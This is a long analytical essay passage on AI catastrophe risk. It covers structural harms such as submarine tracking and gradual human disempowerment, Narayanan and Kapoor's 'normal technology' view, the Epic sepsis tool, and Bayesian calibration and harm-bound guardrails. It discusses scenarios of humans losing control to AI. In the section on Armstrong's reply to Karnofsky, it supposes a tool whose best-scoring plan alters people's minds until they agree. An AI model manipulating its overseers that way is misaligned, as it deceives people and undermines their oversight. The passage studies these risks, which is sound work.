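Nuclear weapons are evidence against the view that great destruction must be expensive. Nielsen estimates that one type of American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power, whereas the same energy bought as electricity would cost around $50,000. But a terrorist's main obstacle is getting the fissile material, which counts against the idea that knowledge is enough. A recipe for ruin would have to avoid such a bottleneck. In the 1970s at least two people worked out plausible bomb designs after reading a weapons designer's published remarks, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has built either.

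Another reassuring argument is that if a simple arrangement of matter could wreck the world, it would have arisen by chance already. An example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. The oceans have been rearranging water molecules for billions of years without producing it. Nielsen replies that random rearrangement tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, while someone who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones on purpose. His reply shows that the argument from chance is weak, but gives no reason to think that ice-nine or anything like it is possible.

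Even if recipes exist, AI might not find them soon. Nielsen expects the need for experiments to slow AI down in medicine, because the details of the human body depend on accidents of evolution and nobody can work them out by thought alone. The same need should slow down anyone designing a disease. He expects faster discoveries where scientists already have accurate theories.

How dangerous a piece of knowledge is depends on the state of the world as well as on physics. A germ that would devastate one population may do little in another that is already immune. Nielsen therefore now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, and people can reduce that vulnerability by building defences.

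If there turns out to be no cheap way to kill people on a massive scale, lone attackers are less of a danger, but states can already kill tens of millions of people with expensive weapons, and an AI system without goals could help them build more. That possibility alone counts against reading A. Cheap methods would make the problem much harder to govern, because preventing a catastrophe would mean stopping thousands of unknown people rather than restraining a few governments.

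## The view that reliance on AI tools could end human control without anyone intending it

Some researchers think AI could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody wants, even if every system works as its designers intended. By contrast, terrorists and ambitious officials want the harm they could cause or the power they could gain with AI.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who study AI risk often divide it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out structural harm, which comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, and the harm did not require anyone to misuse them. But because the timetables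 interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Stopping one careless skier does little good if many others are about to cross the same slope.

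The categories can overlap. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after engineers had turned off its emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash was an accident, but competition helped cause it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, rather than a separate category. The cases that matter most for the question of goals are those in which incentives alone cause the harm, without error or malice.

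### An accurate predictor in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack. Missile submarines provide this ability because they are hard to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the fear that AI could make them easier to track.

Suppose a navy trains a predictor on old sonar recordings to give a calibrated probability that a submarine is in a given patch of ocean. The navy wants it only for defence. A rival country has four missile submarines at sea. If the navy has a 10% chance of locating each one, independently, its chance of locating all four is one in 10,000. If the predictor raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of locating all four rises to about 66%. The rival can then no longer count on having anything left to retaliate with. In a crisis, its leaders might fire first for fear of losing their weapons if they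 wait.

The predictor in this example makes no mistake and has no preference between war and peace. If the war killed tens of millions of people, the example would be a counterexample to reading A, the claim that an AI catastrophe can happen only if the AI has goals of its own.

The predictor might be dangerous even if it doesn't work. After workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017, Geist and Lohn concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. The specialists disagreed about whether a working system was possible. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it was, but a group that included a prominent AI researcher thought states could fool it with misleading signals.

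Recent evidence suggests that submarines will stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, modestly improved detection. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The example is therefore more useful as an illustration of how an accurate predictor could cause a war than as a forecast of one, though leaders could still overestimate what a rival's system can do.

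### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural harm that would happen more slowly than a nuclear war. People would lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaced their participation. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less visible but more important influence because the institutions have always needed them to function.

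Most people have money to spend because employers need their work, and companies make what workers want because workers spend their wages. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and generally obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on oil revenue or similar income, and whose governments have less reason to listen to citizens they hardly tax. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

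Culture depends on people's attention. An ideology spreads only if people adopt it and pass it on, so one that ruins every community that adopts it eventually runs out of followers.

If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and a loss of human control in one area can cause losses in another. Suppose automation pushes wages down, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an allowance. Families can still pay the rent, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The companies can spend some of their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to protect workers the next time.

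Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

The paper concludes that none of this requires "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their own incentives are enough. Yet many of its examples involve AI systems that act, such as systems that trade, command resources or even own themselves. These examples do not show what would happen if AI systems only answered questions.

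### A country that uses only tools

In a hypothetical country, AI systems only forecast, score, draft and recommend. Developers train them on fixed archives, and a person must approve every output before anyone acts on it.

An insurance company's managers give their claims staff a tool that drafts decisions and letters. Their competitors already have one and charge less, so the company would lose customers without it. One clerk can now do the work of ten, and she has little bargaining power because nine former colleagues could replace her. Kulveit and colleagues often describe this step as AI systems taking over whole jobs, but it does not require agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI.

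A bank uses a scoring tool to estimate whether borrowers will repay. The loan officer makes the decision, but she has to explain herself if she overrides the score and the borrower defaults, so she follows it. Companies with few employees score well because they have lower fixed costs in a bad year, so more of the money goes to them. Applicants also lose the chance to persuade someone who knows them. The published version of this argument assumes AI agents, because in it AI systems increasingly make the investment decisions and control the money themselves.

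A newspaper editor uses a recommendation tool that forecasts which articles subscribers will finish. She commissions more of those because the paper needs the income. Few people finish articles about lending rules, so she stops running them, and voters hear less about changes they might have opposed. The tool is a borderline case of a goal-free system, because if the newspaper adjusted it through live experiments on readers, the newspaper would be selecting outputs for their effects on people. Kulveit and colleagues go further and imagine AI systems that create culture for one another and could sustain an anti-human ideology without human followers. A recommendation tool cannot do that because it still depends on human readers.

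Suppose a finance minister's forecasting tool shows that most tax revenue now comes from a few companies with large data centres, which might leave if taxes rose. She lowers their taxes and spends less on universities, since fewer jobs need graduates. That balances this year's budget, but ordinary taxpayers lose some of their influence over the government, and this can happen without any AI agents.

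In a country that has only AI tools, a police chief might use one to forecast where protests will form and send officers early to prevent violence. This makes it harder for citizens to put pressure on the government through street protests. The published version of the argument also has autonomous weapons replacing soldiers and police, which assumes AI agents. With only tools, the government still needs human officers to turn up, and they can refuse.

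Legislators use one AI tool to draft bills and another to forecast their effects. They accept most of the drafts because their own are worse. If voters elect a different party, its ministers face the same forecasts and foreign competitors, so they make much the same choices.

Nobody in this country planned to take power away from the public, and everyone had a good reason for each decision. But the country still needs many people's work. Suppose office workers receive half of the 60% of output that goes to labour, and tools cut their pay by 90%. If nothing else changes, labour's share falls to 33%. That would be a huge loss, but nurses, builders and lorry drivers would still be working, paying taxes and able to strike. Replacing them too would take machines that act in the world, which means agents as well as tools. Tools alone could plausibly weaken most people's influence a great deal,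 while leaving more influence with those who own the tools or approve their outputs.

Another well-known story of slow catastrophe does not fill this gap, because it concerns systems that pursue goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, such as fewer *reported* crimes, at the expense of what they really want. Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* originally treated this as a risk from systems that are not agents. Christiano replied in the comments that he had not meant to distinguish between agents and other systems, and that the systems he had in mind understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. He did not think that Facebook's news feed, as it then worked, meaningfully steered the future towards political polarisation.

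### Harms that make each other worse

Even without making people unnecessary, AI tools might contribute to a catastrophe by leaving society too weak to survive a shock. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with "decisive" catastrophes, which happen all at once. In her account, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, AI gradually damages political and economic structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

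In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) develops a similar idea in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to be much worse together than they would be separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

The interaction matters most when one harm reduces a society's ability to deal with another. Suppose a city has 900 hospital beds and normally needs 500. It would still have enough if a cyberattack closed 300 beds, or if an outbreak raised the number of patients to 800. If both happened in the same week, 200 patients would have no bed. Bales gives several ways this could happen to a whole society. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong, and wealthy people could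 protect themselves and see little reason to help.

Bales assumes there will be no AI agents with insatiable, unbounded goals, but he allows for ordinary agents, such as military drones or an AI chief executive. His model therefore does not show that goal-free systems alone could cause a catastrophe. Much of the argument would still work without such agents, because a person can spread disinformation or carry out a cyberattack with a tool. He also accepts that one harm can sometimes prevent other harms, as when a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones.

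### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, he finds many feedback loops in which one loss leads to another, but none in which losses provoke a reaction that slows the process. He thinks this makes both scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops and society has to accept the consequences.

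History suggests that people resist technology that threatens their work. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Neither revolt had much lasting effect, but Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička can imagine societies splitting between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it.

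People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what AI does. If the public blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the anger is just as real as if AI had caused them. Psychological reactions could have opposing effects, since some people become attached to AI companions, while others try to regain freedom they feel a machine is limiting.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Early decisions can keep countries on different paths for a long time. He therefore thinks many futures are possible, including a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely advanced AI changes society so abruptly that the change redirects the technology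 or stops it from arriving.

The best reply is that people need leverage to resist. Strikes and mutinies put pressure on employers and rulers who need workers and soldiers. If AI has already replaced those workers and soldiers, even furious people could fail to regain control. They might also react too late. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments concentrate on visible crises while slow losses continue, although its scenario assumes highly capable AI systems that direct the economy. Differences between countries may not help much either, if those that restrict AI fall behind those that do not.

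This reply is convincing about the late stages of disempowerment but much less convincing about the early ones, when employers and governments still need people. If labour's share of output fell from 60% by one percentage point a year, it would still be 40% after twenty years, which would give people a long time to organise. In the tools-only country, people would keep some leverage indefinitely, so Jedlička's objection is especially strong there.

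Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out. His alternative, a violent conflict over AI, could itself be a catastrophe. The criticism also doesn't undermine Bales's aim, because a plausible danger can be worth preparing for even if it is not the most likely future.

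### Could people take control back?

A country's people can lose their influence over it while it remains rich and orderly. That would not involve tens of millions of deaths or a collapse, so it would count as a catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines survivors as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

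Ngo asked Christiano why people could not keep working on the problem and replace the AI systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep failing, especially if growth became so fast that they had little time. Eventually they might try to replace the systems and find that they couldn't, or they might no longer understand the world well enough to notice anything wrong. This answer depends on explosive growth and on AI systems that steer events, so it does not apply to a country that uses only tools.

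If a country's banks relied on an AI tool to assess loans, its government could still ban the tool, and the tool would do nothing to stop it. Replacing it would be difficult, though. If few people still knew how to assess a loan, training more might take six years, while the minister who ordered it might face an election in four. Foreign competitors would keep using their tools in the meantime. These are strong reasons to delay, and each year of delay could make the change harder, but it would still be possible. Countries have rebuilt their institutions after losing wars, though often with outside help that would not be available if every country had the same problem.

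People could also stop wanting control back. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that AI could gradually change the culture from which people get their values, so that they never feel the change as a loss and never resist it. This loss of control might last a long time even if no AI opposed correction. It is also the hardest kind of disempowerment to identify, because an outside observer might see only a society that has changed its mind. A later generation could change its mind again, provided it still had the means to act.

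The loss of control could most clearly become permanent if powerful people prevented its reversal. Officials who benefit from the new arrangement could use forecasting tools to find opponents early and stop them from organising. But they would still need officers to make the arrests, and every dictatorship so far has had to survive the deaths of its leaders. To stop depending on other people, they would need AI systems that could enforce their orders.

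## The view that AI tools will cause only limited, recoverable harm

Accidents, misuse and damaging competition existed long before AI, and societies have usually recovered from them. Some researchers expect the harm from AI tools to follow the pattern of harm from cars, electricity and the internet. They think it may be serious but should come slowly enough for institutions to notice and respond.

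### From route planners to AI services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a safe kind of AI. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent agents. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver can reject the route, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick her into taking it.

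Karnofsky described a tool and an agent that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could usually choose to build the tool, since almost all software already worked that way. He also thought a very capable tool would be "far more safe" than a very capable agent.

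Stuart Armstrong replied in *Tools versus agents* that the difficulty lies in explaining the tool's plans to people. A driver can check a route on a map, but a plan to end a recession might consist of thousands of payments, emails and lines of code, and a minister would have to trust the tool's summary of their effects. If programmers defined a good summary as one that people would later agree with, the highest-scoring plan might be one that altered people's minds until they agreed. A commenter suggested that Karnofsky had a more transparent and less powerful tool in mind. If so, his proposal works only for plans that people can check, which excludes many of the problems they most want help with.

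In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to a whole economy. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. A translation service might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, yet use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler also expected people to keep making the most important decisions themselves. A navy might let software aim its anti-missile guns because a human would be too slow, but a government deciding whether to go to war has time to consider advice and a lot to lose by giving up the choice.

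Neither Karnofsky nor Drexler claimed the harm would be small. Karnofsky was comparing tools with agents, and Drexler warned that AI services could help bad actors and could please people while harming them. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that language models had made the risks of AI services "more concrete and urgent". He also thought companies would probably build general-purpose agents, though he saw little need for them.

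### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that institutions can contain the harm. They use "normal" to mean that a technology's effects arrive over decades and depend on what people and organisations decide to do. They count electricity as normal in this sense, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

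One reason for the delay is that a new invention is of limited use until people reorganise their work around it. Electricity took nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero could master chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not put unreliable cars on busy streets. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical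 methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason for optimism is that people can keep control of how they use AI. They prefer methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as audits before release, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual events, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. They don't rely on people approving every output, as in the tools-only country, because they think that arrangement usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less careful competitor. They expect market forces to encourage the controls they prefer because unreliable products lose money. Among self-driving car companies, the relatively cautious Waymo moved ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

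Narayanan and Kapoor, like Bengio, expect AI to keep getting more capable. Bengio responds by trying to remove AI systems' goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would stop capable systems from gaining power, mostly by limiting the tools and permissions they are given. This approach makes a system's goals less important, because such limits, if they work, should also contain many systems that do have goals.

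The third reason is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse through the model itself, because the model often lacks the context to recognise it. A fraudster's request for a persuasive email looks much like a shop's. They prefer to strengthen defences at the point of attack, with email filters, safer browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. Nielsen recommends similar defences, although he is far more worried about what AI will discover.

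"AI as Normal Technology" opposes relying on secrecy or licences to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It argues that if a model leaked or training became much cheaper, dangerous capabilities would spread to a society that had not prepared for them.

The essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not address the worry about submarines and nuclear war. It also describes mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy as extremely serious risks, though unlikely to be existential. A harm that is "limited" in this sense could therefore still ruin many people's lives.

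### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool from Epic, an electronic health records company, to illustrate how hard it is to use AI safely. The tool, which has no goals of its own, estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills many patients unless doctors treat it early. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. One problem was that its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

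*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) studied 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. The error rates that Patient Safety Solutions reports from the study imply that, in every 1,000 stays, the tool flagged only 23 of about 70 patients with sepsis and gave more than 150 false alarms. Doctors were still looking for sepsis themselves, which limited the damage a missed alert could do. But it also meant that the tool added little, because only about 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the tool and not treated promptly by doctors.

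Epic later released a second version. Researchers often judge such tools by how likely they are to rate a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The original scored 0.63 in the 2021 study. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays. The new version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied a lot between hospitals, but outside criticism followed by a better product is what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope to see.

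The tool's spread fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. They write that they have seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when the 2021 study appeared. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* quotes the researchers' explanation that hospitals could easily add the tool to their existing record systems and that federal regulation was loose.

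They also blame the failure on the difficulty of checking complex models. However, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the original tool as a penalised logistic regression. This fairly simple statistical method belongs to the same family as the old methods whose continued use they treat as a sign of caution. A hospital can use an old method and still fail to test it. According to the study of the second version, health systems still commonly introduce sepsis tools without first checking them on their own patients.

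The tool therefore spread before anyone had checked it properly, and was contained only afterwards. That was probably good enough for an alarm that doctors could ignore. It would have been much less reassuring if doctors had stopped looking for sepsis themselves, or if one mistake could have harmed thousands of patients before researchers could publish a study.

### How quickly AI is spreading

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model. Even so, they think AI may have spread more slowly, because a computer cost far more to try and most people who used AI did so infrequently.

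The wider economy had not changed dramatically by the spring of 2026 either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite the writer Derek Thompson, who worries more than they do about AI's dangers but agrees that AI is changing work slowly. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

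These figures mostly support the claim that AI changes the economy slowly, although the survey is now more than two years old. A company can have access to a tool without reorganising around it. However, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

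The figures do not show whether adoption is slow in high-stakes work, because a survey of adults counts a café owner who uses AI to write a menu the same as a doctor who uses it to choose drug doses. Some employees may also use AI without their employer's knowledge, so the employer's safety checks would not slow them down.

Slow adoption should help most against the gradual loss of human influence, since people would have years to notice and organise. It helps less against misuse, because one attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out.

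### What has to go right

For harm to stay limited, people first have to notice it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is easier in some industries than in others. Investigators can usually identify the car and the company responsible when a self-driving car hits someone, but researchers still disagree about whether social media's recommendation systems have damaged politics, and regulators have been slow to act. The sepsis tool should have been an easy case, because hospitals eventually learn which patients were ill. But the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that even the tool's critics accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of when sepsis began. They thought that definition, which relied on billing codes, was not the one that mattered to patients.

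Recovery also requires errors to be largely independent, so that the places still working can help those that are not. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of many organisations depending on one model, and compare it to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is one of their reasons for wanting more competition between AI developers. They also accept that a single company could become so large that its accident might "take down civilization with it", though they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

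Recovery is easiest when people can undo the mistake, as when a bank reverses a payment or a hospital switches off an alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems whose actions people can reverse, but nobody can take back a published weapon design or a launched missile. For dangerous knowledge, they rely on the later steps being difficult. Someone who learns how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make the materials and equipment harder to get.

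Finally, defenders have to gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. Computer security offers some precedent. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders benefited because they could test their own systems thoroughly and repair the flaws. But the transition was rough, and for a time teenagers could take major shopping sites offline.

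Narayanan and Kapoor return to this problem in their May 2026 essay and concede that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, and that AI might again give them the advantage. This complicates the rest of their argument, because defenders do have to go through that process. A criminal can immediately use a new model to search for software flaws, while a school with one part-time technician may take months to install the fixes. A hospital that is cautious about AI in order to avoid bad tools could also be slow to adopt the ones it needs to defend itself.

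Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, estimate that restricting the most capable models would gain a few months at most, since freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would use that time to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies find and fix their weaknesses. But they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and describe the US government's record on such work as underwhelming. Their confidence that society can recover therefore depends partly on preparations that, by their own account, governments have barely begun.

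## Does a Bayesian predictor stay calibrated when its theories are wrong?

People have a better chance of containing an AI system's mistakes if it warns them when it might be wrong. Bengio and his colleagues want Scientist AI to do this by giving calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% probable turn out true. They rely on Bayesian reasoning, which works well when one of the theories under consideration is true. When none is true, which statisticians call misspecification, a Bayesian predictor can become almost certain of something false, and more data can make the problem worse.

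### Averaging over theories

A Bayesian predictor starts by giving each theory a prior, which is the theory's probability before the predictor takes any data into account. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ (sum of the same product over all theories)

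The result is the posterior. To answer a question, the predictor averages the answers of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

Suppose engineers have two equally probable theories about a levee. If its core is dry, it has a 99.9% chance of surviving tomorrow's flood, but if its core is waterlogged, the chance is only 60%. A sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 if the core is dry and 0.3 if it is waterlogged. The posteriors are now 70% and 30%, and averaging the two predictions with these weights gives about an 88% chance of survival. A system that used only the more probable theory would have reported 99.9%, and the mayor might not have ordered an evacuation.

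Averaging over theories guards against overconfidence because each theory keeps some influence as long as the data leave it plausible. It does not help with a theory that nobody included. If the engineers had never thought of water in the core, the answer would have been 99.9% with or without averaging.

### Calibrated by its own lights

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be calibrated. "Coherent" means that his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose a weather forecaster learns each day whether it rained before he forecasts the next day, and someone checks him on a selection of days, such as all those on which he gave about a 30% chance of rain. The checker can choose the days by any rule that uses only information available before the weather happens.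 As the number of selected days grows, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will converge on his average forecast for them.

The theorem holds with probability one only according to the forecaster's own beliefs, which may have little to do with the weather. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but they will probably prove wrong within a week.

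Dawid saw the result as a problem for Bayesian theory. If for years the temperature exceeded a forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days, most people would suspect his method, but a coherent forecaster would have to dismiss the possibility that he was miscalibrated. As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains, a Bayesian may learn something about the sequence of outcomes from his miscalibration, but he can never conclude from it that he should change how he reasons.

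Under mild conditions, the forecaster will be calibrated if the theories he takes seriously include the true one. If they don't, he may still pass a simple test of calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days but on 60% of days that follow a rainy day. A forecaster whose theories all treat days as independent will eventually give a 30% chance of rain every day, which matches the overall frequency of rain. But after a rainy day, when people most need to know about floods, his forecast is half what it should be.

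No forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) pointed out that, for any method, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast in a way that makes the method miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, strengthened this result by showing that any given method is miscalibrated on almost every sequence, in a topological sense that does not measure how often those sequences occur. The weather does not respond to forecasts, but people do. If a town stops maintaining its pumps whenever a trusted predictor gives a low probability of flooding, the low forecasts become too low. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration on every sequence by adding random noise to the forecasts, but the noise makes them less accurate.

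Dawid's theorem also assumes feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reported in *A subjectivist view of calibration* that a coherent Bayesian who knows the outcomes of all earlier events always expects to be calibrated, but one without this feedback expects this only under narrower conditions. Scientist AI's data would be fixed, so it would get no feedback until somebody trained a new version. Suppose a new type of ventilator has a fault that affects either 10% or 50% of machines, and the data make the two equally likely. The predictor gives every machine a 30% chance of having the fault. That is the right answer given the data, but if a thousand hospitals ask, the fault will affect either about 10% or about 50% of their machines, so the 30% estimate will be too high for all of them or too low for all of them.

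Bayesian reasoning is calibrated when its own assumptions hold, and statisticians use this fact to test their software. Stan's *bayes is calibrated by construction* describes how they draw a "true" value from the prior, simulate data from it, and check that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Passing shows that the software calculates the posterior correctly, but not that the theories are right. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, estimates from an analysis of horsefly evolution passed a calibration test of this general kind, even though a separate check showed that the model of the evolutionary tree did not quite fit.

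### A bound on harm

A guardrail needs an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm according to the true theory, even though nobody can identify that theory for certain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their predictions could be badly wrong if that member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts must be at least as high as the correct one.

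In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail has to take their posteriors into account. The proof relies on the fact that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much of its probability, because it generated the data. For any small number δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. It follows that, with the same probability:

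true probability of harm ≤ (largest value, over all theories, of posterior × predicted harm) ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

The true theory is on the list, so its posterior times its predicted harm cannot exceed the largest such product for any theory on the list. Dividing that largest product by the lowest posterior the true theory is likely to have then gives an upper limit on the harm the true theory predicts.

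Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001, and the designers want the bound to hold with 99% probability, so δ is 0.01. The divisor is the product of these two numbers, 0.00001. To certify that the probability of harm is below 1%, the largest value of posterior times predicted harm must be below one in ten million. A theory with a posterior of 50% would therefore have to predict a chance of harm below one in five million. If it predicted one in 10,000, the bound would be 500%, which is uninformative. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the divisor is zero and there is no bound.

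The 2024 paper also proves a tighter bound that avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is among those kept with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This rule can be very cautious, since one improbable theory that predicts a high probability of harm is enough to block an action.

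Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options and exploded if its reward exceeded a threshold. The experiment began with 1,024 possible reward rules, each with a prior of about 0.001. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small α prevented most deaths but rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary averaged prediction. One of the 1,024 rules was always true, so the experiment did not test what happens when all the rules are wrong.

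### Two wrong theories and a fair coin

Suppose a predictor considers only two theories about a coin, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60%, and gives each a prior of 50%. The coin is fair, so both theories are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. When the difference is 12, the odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to one, in favour of one theory, which then has a posterior above 99%.

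After 10,000 flips, a result of 5,006 heads and 4,994 tails, a difference of only 12, is enough to make the predictor 99% sure that the coin favours heads. A fair coin produces a difference at least this large in about 91% of runs. The average difference is about 80, which gives odds of more than 100 trillion to one that the coin favours the side that came up more often.

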